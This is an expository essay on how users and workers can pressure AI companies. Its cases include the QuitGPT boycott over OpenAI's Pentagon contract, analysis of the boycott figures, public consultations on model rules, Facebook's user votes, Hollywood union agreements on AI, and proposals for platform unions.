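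On Saturday, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT drew 30,000 upvotes. On Monday, March 2, Altman published new contract language and wrote that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday, after the company had announced the change.

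OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the earlier and later versions of the main clauses. Its title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Subject | Terms published February 28 | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | Also no intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
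| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work allowed within listed laws | The Pentagon's own agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The surveillance clause closed a gap. The original mentioned only private information, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that this would have left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing data and financial details bought from data brokers. But the new clauses cover only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and outside readers disagreed about how much weight a court would give those words. OpenAI says in its statement that the department "affirmed" the exclusion of the NSA, but the two clauses it quotes don't include that exclusion. The parties hadn't formally signed the change when Axios reported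 it.

If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI says it could end the contract. Users have no way to enforce it.

### How to read the boycott figures

Most news reports repeated figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before, and US downloads fell 13 percent. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday.

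A 295 percent rise is a change in a daily count. It isn't a share of users. Suppose 10,000 people uninstall the app on an ordinary day and 100 million have it installed. After the rise, the count is

10,000 × (1 + 2.95) = 39,500,

which is about 0.04 percent of installations, and a quarter of those people would have left anyway.

Uninstalls continued, peaking in the week of March 9 to 15 at about 200 percent above the app's average, according to a later Sensor Tower analysis summarised in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). If uninstalls had stayed at three times the assumed normal level for all 16 days from February 28 to March 15, the extra 20,000 a day would total 320,000 people, or 0.32 percent of installations. Some of them may have kept paying, since deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and others may have kept using the service in a web browser.

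ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14 percent on Friday before falling 13 percent on Saturday, which left them about 1 percent below Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 = 0.99). Daily US users also fell 13 percent on Saturday but were only 2 percent below the previous week, so much of that drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

Claude's downloads rose 37 percent one day and 51 percent the next, more than doubling, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. On Monday, Claude's daily users worldwide rose 10 percent and ChatGPT's rose 3 percent. If that ratio also held for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users that day as Claude.

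Claude's rise had other causes too. Claude had ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and it had been in the top ten since.

### Use and revenue afterwards

Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT has led every day since, but by a smaller margin than before. ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413 percent year over year in March and 132 percent in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that increase was to be expected because more people had the app.

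Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May. ChatGPT's share of the worldwide audience fell below half for the first time in March, but the market was growing so fast that its app still reached a billion monthly users in May (Sensor Tower, 2026).

OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers in February. By December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The December figure for paying users may include business users, whom OpenAI counted separately in February, and many of the newer subscribers may be on a cheaper plan.

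OpenAI's revenue also grew, to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

OpenAI had commercial trouble in the spring. Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling to keep subscribers. The Journal attributed this to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses and the growing popularity of Google's Gemini. The boycott may have contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published how many users cancelled, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the campaign.

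A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If 100,000 people cancel a $20 subscription for a year, OpenAI loses

100,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 million.

The $24 million loss would have been about 0.05 percent of OpenAI's latest annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Even at the second quarter's lower pace of about $27 billion a year, it would have been only 0.09 percent. To reduce $50 billion in revenue by 1 percent, about 2.1 million subscribers would have to stay away for a year. The campaign also could not reach many of OpenAI's customers, since businesses supplied more than half of its revenue by the third quarter, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

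The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would have lost that much if about 830,000 subscribers had left for a year.

In a forum discussion of the boycott, *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one contributor asked whether leaving the free tier might help OpenAI, since free users pay nothing and their leaving would save computing power. That has become less likely because free users now bring in some money through advertisements. OpenAI began testing these in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the number shown rose more than sevenfold between March and May.

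### How many people took part

QuitGPT's totals differed in size and in what they counted. Early reports include Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* gives a later figure.

| Date | Claim | What it counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared boycott messages or registered on the website | Tech Newsday |
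| Later that week | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of their boycott | FOX 4 |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data" | Tom's Guide |
| June | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel a subscription | Everything-PR News |

The last figure is more likely to be an old total with a new description than a count of the most committed participants. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* had already quoted the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the campaign, as saying that over 700,000 people had joined. A comment underneath soon updated this to 1.2 million.

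None of the totals measures how many people left. Someone who had never used ChatGPT could share a post and add to the count. Visitors to the website could tick several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled, and the counter seemed to include anyone who ticked at least one. If all 2.5 million had been weekly users and had left, ChatGPT would have lost 0.28 percent of its 900 million weekly users.

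The introduction to *Raving Against the Machine* credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel, but in the interview the organisers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. They say this reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so there was no market price to check this against. The sum is about 31 times what 200,000 subscribers pay in a year, which suggests that somebody multiplied the lost revenue by a valuation ratio. Psst.org hadn't verified either of the organisers' figures.

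### Why OpenAI changed the contract

OpenAI could see the boycott's effect. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775 percent on the Saturday, and OpenAI could track cancellations in its own records before outsiders had an estimate. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* says users' departures and staff objections together got the company's attention. But uninstalls peaked a week or more after OpenAI amended the contract, so the worst losses could have caused the amendment only if OpenAI feared them in advance.

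Staff had more direct leverage. OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public, and Townhall reports that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a protest letter. Altman wrote his message about the amendment for staff before posting it on X, and planned to meet them all the next day. OpenAI can lose 100,000 subscribers with little trouble, but a few dozen senior researchers would be hard to replace, and Anthropic would have been glad to hire them.

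Critics in the press and elsewhere also supplied the content of the change, because a company can't learn from a cancelled subscription that its contract overlooks data bought from brokers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, said it had become clear over the weekend that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI might make legal surveillance possible. The amendment dealt with that problem but didn't end the criticism. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations had only raised more questions.

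Anthropic's refusal strengthened this pressure by showing that a provider could turn the Pentagon down and by giving people who left ChatGPT an alternative. Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, so any gap between the two companies' positions was embarrassing.

The concession was also easy to make. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier and had reason to keep the next, so it agreed to the new wording within days. One of its officials told Axios that the change showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance.

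QuitGPT's original demand, made since February, was for an end to the donations. Unlike the push to change the contract, it had no help from a staff revolt or a rival's example, and it got nothing. The boycott probably made OpenAI act faster on the contract, but there is little sign that it could have won the change alone.

### What makes a threat to leave credible

A provider has reason to fear a threat to leave only if the users would still carry it out after the provider had refused. Suppose a subscriber values ChatGPT at $30 a month and a rival at $28, and each charges $20. Moving her history and learning the new product would take time that she values at $60. In the first year, leaving would leave her worse off by

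12 × ($30 − $28) + $60 = $84,

so she will go only if the disputed rule matters to her by at least that much. If she can bring the moving cost down to $10, the figure drops to $34. If she already uses both products, it is about $24.

Many enthusiasts use several AI assistants. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users in late 2025 and found that 82.4 percent of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two assistants, and 52.9 percent used at least three. They conclude that switching costs are negligible. But they recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and four in five respondents used AI daily, so the result may not apply to someone who uses ChatGPT twice a week and has never tried another assistant. Habit also seems to matter, since people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point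 scale than people who had come to it from a competitor.

Bregman told ChatGPT users that switching to an alternative takes ten seconds, but they can switch back just as quickly. This ease of return is a drawback for organisers, because a provider that expects users to come back has less reason to concede.

#### Moving chats and memory

Before closing an account, a user should download its contents. FOX 4 reported analysts' advice to save past ChatGPT conversations with the export function before deleting them. In the EU, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided and to pass it to another company.

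An archive of old chats doesn't make a new assistant familiar with its user, though. Around the time of the boycott, Anthropic released a feature for importing memory, the notes an assistant keeps about a person's preferences and projects. Users still have to rebuild custom GPTs and connections to other software by hand, and they can't export a model's personality.

Companies face larger switching costs than individuals. Besanson (2026) explains in *The Inference Bottleneck* that a business can become dependent on one provider by building its product around a particular model's features or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on the business's own data). Software that routes requests to interchangeable models reduces this dependence if the business installs it before a dispute starts.

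When an institution does leave, the AI company loses far more money than when one person cancels. QuitGPT's organisers say that one person at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an AI contract worth over a million dollars a year. About 4,200 ChatGPT Plus subscribers together pay a million dollars a year.

#### Models a group can run itself

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The developer can't retire that copy, add a new system prompt to it or route its users to a different model. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but a group with the skills can change them by training the model further.

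Such models are good enough for much ordinary work. By late 2026 the best of them, mostly Chinese, were some months behind the strongest closed models. Smaller versions that fit on a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated their lag at up to a year in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). The gap may hardly matter to a group that writes letters and summarises documents, but a programmer who gives an assistant a day's work at a time would notice it quickly.

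The cost of running a shared model depends mainly on memory. An open model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, the server costs $20 an hour, or $14,400 for 30 days. If 720 members split the cost, each would pay $20, the same as a ChatGPT subscription. If 100 members split it, each would pay $144. One server may also be too slow if many members use it at the same time, and somebody has to maintain it.

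A small group would usually do better to pay a hosting company for each request. The host could raise its prices or drop the model, but the group could move the same model to another host. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up only about 15 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer for little more than the cost of electricity.

Users who run a model themselves escape a provider's rules but don't change those rules for anyone else. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon would have been the same if every member of QuitGPT had switched to a model on their own server. The option helps a campaign mainly as a fallback that rival providers can't take away. If every large provider accepted the same military terms, switching between them would achieve nothing, but a group could still leave them all.

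### When boycotts succeed

The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of large American companies between 1990 and 2005. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention and when their reputation was already in decline. Lost sales mattered less than organisers tend to assume. By King's count, roughly a quarter of the boycotts that reached the national news won some concession.

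This fits the ChatGPT case well. The direct loss of revenue was tiny, but the coverage was enormous and came just as OpenAI was competing with Anthropic to be seen as responsible. It also suggests that QuitGPT's inflated totals may have worked as publicity, even though they are nearly useless for measuring how many users left. VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) was one of many pages that told readers millions had responded.

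The volume of boycott calls online is a poor guide to what customers do. In 2020 the head of the food company Goya praised Trump, and calls for a boycott spread widely on social media. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent because supporters bought more, then returned to normal within three weeks.

A fall in sales during a boycott may have another cause. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that the American boycott over France's opposition to the Iraq war cut sales of French wine by 26 percent at its peak and 13 percent over six months. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz had argued in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (2007) that there was no boycott effect, because French wine sales peak around the holidays and drop soon afterwards every year. ChatGPT's weekend lull could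 likewise be mistaken for the effect of a boycott.

Boycotts reduce sales for longer when there is a close substitute. Bud Light lost more than a quarter of its US sales in 2023 after conservative drinkers objected to its work with a transgender influencer, and the loss lasted many months. Other light beers were on the same shelf at about the same price. The ease of switching also affects who joins. *Why We Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004), a survey of consumers about a company that was closing factories, found that people were less likely to take part if they would miss the product and more likely if they thought the boycott could work.

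QuitGPT's organisers had learned this lesson, and quoted Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are "narrow, and they are easy". In his campaign Resist and Unsubscribe, the business academic Scott Galloway originally asked people to give up products from ten companies, including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). According to QuitGPT, he later narrowed the campaign to ChatGPT.

In September 2026, the scientist Gary Marcus urged people to boycott all generative AI, arguing that its developers had no serious plan for its risks (Marcus, 2026, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*). Participants in that boycott have no substitute to switch to, so they give up much more than people who boycott a single product.

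### The critics who leave

Hirschman's warning about the parents who move their children to private schools also applies to boycotts. QuitGPT described ChatGPT's users as young and progressive, and those who left over the Pentagon deal presumably cared more about surveillance than those who stayed. If OpenAI later weakens the contract, fewer customers will be left to object.

People who leave can make up for some of this by staying organised. QuitGPT kept a list of supporters, published its demands and held protests, so OpenAI continued to hear from people who no longer used its product. A group could also have some members cancel and others keep their accounts to test whether the rule has changed. Those who stayed would have to keep paying or use the free version, and put up with being called hypocrites.

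The loss is more serious when the critics are staff. QuitGPT's organisers say many people in the technology industry have told them they might leave their jobs to join the campaign. An OpenAI engineer who did so would be free to speak but could no longer question Altman at a staff meeting or see how the Pentagon uses the models.

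## Turning a concession into a binding rule

A group that wins a concession still has to make sure the company honors it. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again, but its users got 15 days. OpenAI tightened its contract with the Pentagon during a boycott, but only OpenAI and the government can enforce the new clauses.

How firmly a rule binds a provider depends on who else can invoke it, what happens if the provider ignores it, and whether the provider can rewrite it alone. The table ranks the main forms a rule can take from weakest to strongest.

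| Form | Who can invoke it | What happens if the provider ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Anyone can quote it; a regulator can act if it misled consumers | Bad publicity, and occasionally a case for deception |
| Consultation | Participants can point to the published results | Usually nothing |
| User vote | Voters, if the provider's terms make the result binding | Possibly a claim for breach of those terms, which the provider wrote and may be able to amend |
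| Contract | The parties to it, or a union on behalf of its members | Arbitration or a lawsuit, until the contract expires |
| Law | Regulators, and anyone the law allows to sue | Fines or court orders, until the legislature changes the law |

The ranking is rough. A promise of 90 days' notice may be worth more than a consultation whose results nobody has to respond to. OpenAI has made some fairly precise promises in its Model Spec, including one never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. A user who finds a breach can quote the promise to the company.

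Promises sometimes have legal force too. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, obtained a binding order in 2012 and fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. But users couldn't enforce the order themselves, and a company can avoid such cases by promising less. Partly for this reason, Monteiro (2026) argues in *Platform Federalism* that holding platforms to their own pledges doesn't meaningfully limit their power.

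### What companies did with public consultations

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. During training, a grader model picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle, so changing the list changes what the chatbot learns.

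In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had read about or discussed generative AI. The sample was matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups, to vote on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

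The software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. A statement could reach this with about 85 percent support in both groups, or about 72 percent in one if the other was unanimous. A statement supported by 90 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one would have over 70 percent support overall but score only 0.36, so it would be dropped.

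*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because the smaller group could block a statement that most people supported. But the scoring protects only the groups the software detects. Disabled participants who agreed with everyone else on most subjects would probably have been spread across both groups, and neither group's score would have shown that they objected to a particular statement.

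The organisers also made many decisions themselves. They cut the list to 275 statements during moderation, removing, for example, "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do this at the time. They set the passing score so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and they reworded the statements for training. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* discloses these choices and says reasonable people could disagree with them.

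About half of the concepts and values in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each list and found the two did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model trained on the public's list showed less stereotyping in all nine categories tested, especially disability.

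Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial models. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the principle was that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023, before the consultation. Participants had no right to make Anthropic adopt their other ideas or keep the one it accepted. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with its current constitution, whose named authors are members of its staff and "several Claude models". Anthropic thanks external reviewers in the text for their feedback, but the public did not vote to approve it.

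#### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec twice in 2025. In February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revision that drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the second consultation, for which OpenAI recruited another 1,000 or so people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.

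Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings, but they didn't comment on the Model Spec directly. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time.

This figure partly measures agreement with GPT-5 Thinking and does not show 80 percent support for OpenAI's rules. The model could have misapplied the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the text. If OpenAI compared the rankings two answers at a time, even a random ranking would have matched people's choices about half the time.

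The disagreements were more useful to OpenAI. They were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each proposed amendments to address them. OpenAI's reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content.

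OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Someone judging one persuasive political message can't easily see the danger of a system that writes millions of them, each aimed at a different voter. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The consultation therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't switch off themselves.

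#### Later exercises

In November 2025 Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, held a forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but were more willing if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's summary doesn't mention any rule that a company changed because of the forum. An earlier Meta forum involved 1,545 people in four countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

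The Collective Intelligence Project has continued with a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* says Meta, the AI company Cohere and several government bodies used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't describe any obligation to act on the findings.

### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook went further than any of these companies by writing a binding vote into its terms. In February 2009 it introduced new terms of service that many users hated, and EPIC, a privacy group, began preparing a complaint to the FTC. EPIC's *Facebook Seeks Vote on Site Governance* (2009) records that the company restored the old terms, asked for comments on a replacement and put the revised text to a vote in April.

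Under the scheme, a proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments went to a vote. The result was binding if more than 30 percent of active users took part and advisory otherwise. Three votes took place.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | About 200 million | Over 900 million | Over 1 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
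| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.32% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Result | 74% for the new documents | 87% for keeping the old ones | 88% for keeping the old ones |
| What Facebook did | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents and ended the votes |

In 2009 users voted for Facebook's proposal, and the company treated the vote as valid despite the low turnout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook also said it might lower the turnout threshold, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported. But the threshold was still 30 percent in June 2012, when 297,883 people voted to keep the old documents. Facebook said it would adopt the new ones anyway, in an announcement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance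 Vote*.

In the December vote, Facebook proposed abolishing the voting system itself and sharing data with Instagram, which it had just bought. Schrage (2012) wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had made substantial efforts to tell users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. 589,141 users voted to keep the existing rules and, as DW's *Facebook in the firing line* reports, 79,731 supported the change. The result was only advisory, so Facebook ended the votes anyway.

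Low turnout doesn't show that users were content. They had to choose between two complete sets of long legal documents and couldn't accept or reject individual clauses. Turnout would also have had to rise about 450-fold to meet the threshold, since Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012) put the final figure at 0.067 percent.

The threshold was a percentage, so it became harder to reach as Facebook grew. Campaigners mobilised roughly as many voters in December 2012 as in April 2009, but the number required had risen fivefold. A fixed quorum of 300,000 votes would have made all three results binding and saved the scheme. Facebook could fairly have objected, though, that such a quorum would let a tiny, unrepresentative group decide for a billion people.

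The 668,872 people who chose to vote in December 2012 could have differed from other users in many ways. A random sample avoids much of this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen users vote, the result will usually be within about 3 percentage points of what a vote of all users would produce, as long as most of those invited take part. A provider could agree to be bound by such a panel, but the AI companies have so far used their panels only for advice.

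Facebook could also propose to abolish its user voting system under the same rules as any other amendment, and low turnout allowed the abolition to go ahead. A campaign that wins users the right to vote should therefore ask for a separate rule that the company can't end voting without users' consent. *A Democracy called Facebook?* describes the scheme as the first large-scale attempt to give a global online population a democratic say in data policy, and probably the only one.

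### Hollywood's agreements on AI

Hollywood's writers and actors got enforceable limits on AI by striking for them. When the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, proposed rules on AI in 2023, the studios rejected them and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. The writers struck for 148 days, from May to September, and won a contract that limited the use of AI. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2023) argues that picketing together in Los Angeles helped the strikers, because there they could hold up production of films and series watched worldwide.

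Under the agreement, AI can't be a writer and its output doesn't count as source material. This protects writers' pay and credit, because a studio could otherwise generate a rough script and hire a writer to adapt it on worse terms. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI. Writers can use AI if the studio consents. If the union asks, studios must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how they use AI.

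The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year. Its main concern was digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of an actor's voice or appearance. A studio that makes a replica with an actor's participation must give the actor a reasonably specific description of how it plans to use the replica and get their consent. If the replica performs scenes the actor would otherwise have played in that production, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked. The terms are weaker for synthetic performers, which are computer-generated characters that aren't recognisable actors. A studio that uses one in place of a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment.

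#### How the unions enforce them

If a writer thinks a studio has broken the agreement, the union can file a grievance on the writer's behalf and take it to arbitration, and a federal court can enforce the arbitrator's decision. The union also has lawyers, and it sees complaints from many productions, so it can spot patterns. Chatbot users have to set up their own grievance and arbitration process, find lawyers, and collect complaints themselves.

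Employers also have a legal duty to bargain with a recognised union before they change working conditions. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the US labour board over the use of AI to recreate James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader in the video game *Fortnite*. Jones's family had agreed to this, but their consent couldn't settle the matter for other actors who might have done the job. SAG-AFTRA objected that the company had replaced actors' work without notifying the union or bargaining over the terms.

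Violations are harder to detect. A writer may never learn that an executive used a chatbot to write the notes on a script, and an actor can't inspect a studio's servers for unauthorised replicas. The duty to disclose AI material helps only if the studio obeys it.

The contracts also bind only the studios, which are customers of AI companies, not the companies that train the models. The WGA couldn't settle in 2023 whether anyone could train AI on its members' scripts, so it reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful. In late 2024, after *The Atlantic* reported that AI developers had used dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes, the union could only urge the studios, which own most of the copyrights, to sue.

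A union can still put pressure on a provider directly. After OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. In October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened the safeguards for people who hadn't opted in. This changed Sora's rules for everyone, including people outside the union. But OpenAI made only a public promise, so SAG-AFTRA can't take the company to arbitration for breaking it.

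#### Renewal in 2026

The writers' contract ran until May 1, 2026, and the actors' until June 30, so the unions had to negotiate over AI again less than three years after striking over it. Under US labour law, an employer must generally keep most terms of an expired contract in force until the two sides reach a new agreement or a genuine deadlock, but arbitration of new disputes usually stops when the contract expires.

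Renewing a contract also lets a union fix terms that have become inadequate. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 terms gave it a right to bargain over synthetic performers but set no fee for using them. In 2025 a production company introduced Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", and said talent agents were interested in her. Ahead of the 2026 talks, the union's negotiators discussed a fee, nicknamed the "Tilly tax", that studios would pay to use a synthetic performer. Such a fee would make replacing an actor more expensive even if the union never found out in time to object.

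Some of what the actors won no longer depends on their contract because it has become law. In 2024 California made certain contract clauses on digital replicas unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate them. The wording closely follows SAG-AFTRA's agreement, but the law also protects performers who have never joined a union.

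### Could users bargain with a provider?

Users could in principle negotiate over a chatbot's rules as writers do over scripts. In 2024, the law professor Charlotte Garden proposed "platform unions" that would bargain with social media companies over their terms of use, privacy policies and content rules. She argued that users have power only when they act together, and that they could support their demands with boycotts and strikes.

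Monteiro builds on this proposal but thinks a negotiated document isn't enough. Much of a platform's power lies in how it applies its policies, and events can require changes long before the next round of bargaining. He therefore wants users to govern as well as negotiate. In his scheme, communities of users would have primary authority over content rules, ranking and the design of their own spaces. The platform would keep a limited list of powers, such as intervening when a community fails to remove content that the agreement prohibits.

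Users and the platform would negotiate this division of powers in a "platform compact". Monteiro would have citizens' assemblies draw up the users' demands, and their members would reflect the platform's users as a whole. He prefers this to giving each community a representative, because people could invent communities to gain seats. The company would have no seat in the assemblies and would bargain with them afterwards. A community could also vote to move to another service and take its data, which would make its threat to leave more credible.

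Monteiro doesn't expect companies to accept this voluntarily. Meta spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its Oversight Board and still limited the Board's binding power to the cases it decides. He would therefore make legal immunity conditional on sharing power. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress could offer that protection only to platforms that adopt a compact. He considers a direct legal requirement riskier, partly because the Supreme Court has treated content moderation as speech protected by the First Amendment.

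The plan would need changes for a chatbot. Reddit and Facebook have communities that could take over moderation, while most ChatGPT conversations involve one person and a model. Monteiro admits his scheme is a poor fit for services without communities, and suggests that citizens' assemblies could still help there. Section 230 also gives legislators less leverage over AI companies, since it may not cover answers that a company's own model generates. Legislators could instead attach the same condition to another benefit, such as a future limit on AI developers' liability.

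In VentureBeat, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed letting users choose among many customised models and vote on the few restrictions that apply to all of them. Voters would receive tokens they could also spend on computing power, so voting would involve something of value. They could delegate their votes to experts and earn more tokens by participating well. A written constitution would define which proposals users could make and when the company could veto them.

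This addresses two of the problems with Facebook's votes, because delegation reduces the effort of voting and users could write their own proposals. But tokens worth money may attract people who want the money. They could also give the most active users more votes than people a rule affects just as much. Hall would leave the allocation of votes to the constitution, so a company that wrote the constitution alone would decide who could outvote it.

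#### No duty to bargain

US labour law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a union that represents its workers. It doesn't require the employer to agree to anything, which is why unions still need the threat of a strike. No comparable law requires OpenAI to meet with its users, so it could ignore a users' union with a million members.

Legislatures can extend the duty to bargain beyond employees. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 created bargaining systems for ride-hailing drivers whom the companies treat as independent contractors. But drivers sell their labour, and no such system yet exists for people who only use a service.

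Some customers can negotiate binding terms without a special law. A group of universities that buys thousands of ChatGPT accounts could demand a contract term requiring the provider to keep a named model available until the end of the academic year. If the provider agreed and then broke the term, the universities could sue or stop paying. Students couldn't usually enforce the contract themselves, but they could press their university to ask for the term before it renewed the contract.

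#### Antitrust law

Competition law limits agreements between buyers as well as between sellers. US law exempts workers who organise in unions, but has no general exemption for users. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. But in 1982 it had held that the First Amendment protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Mississippi who were demanding civil rights.

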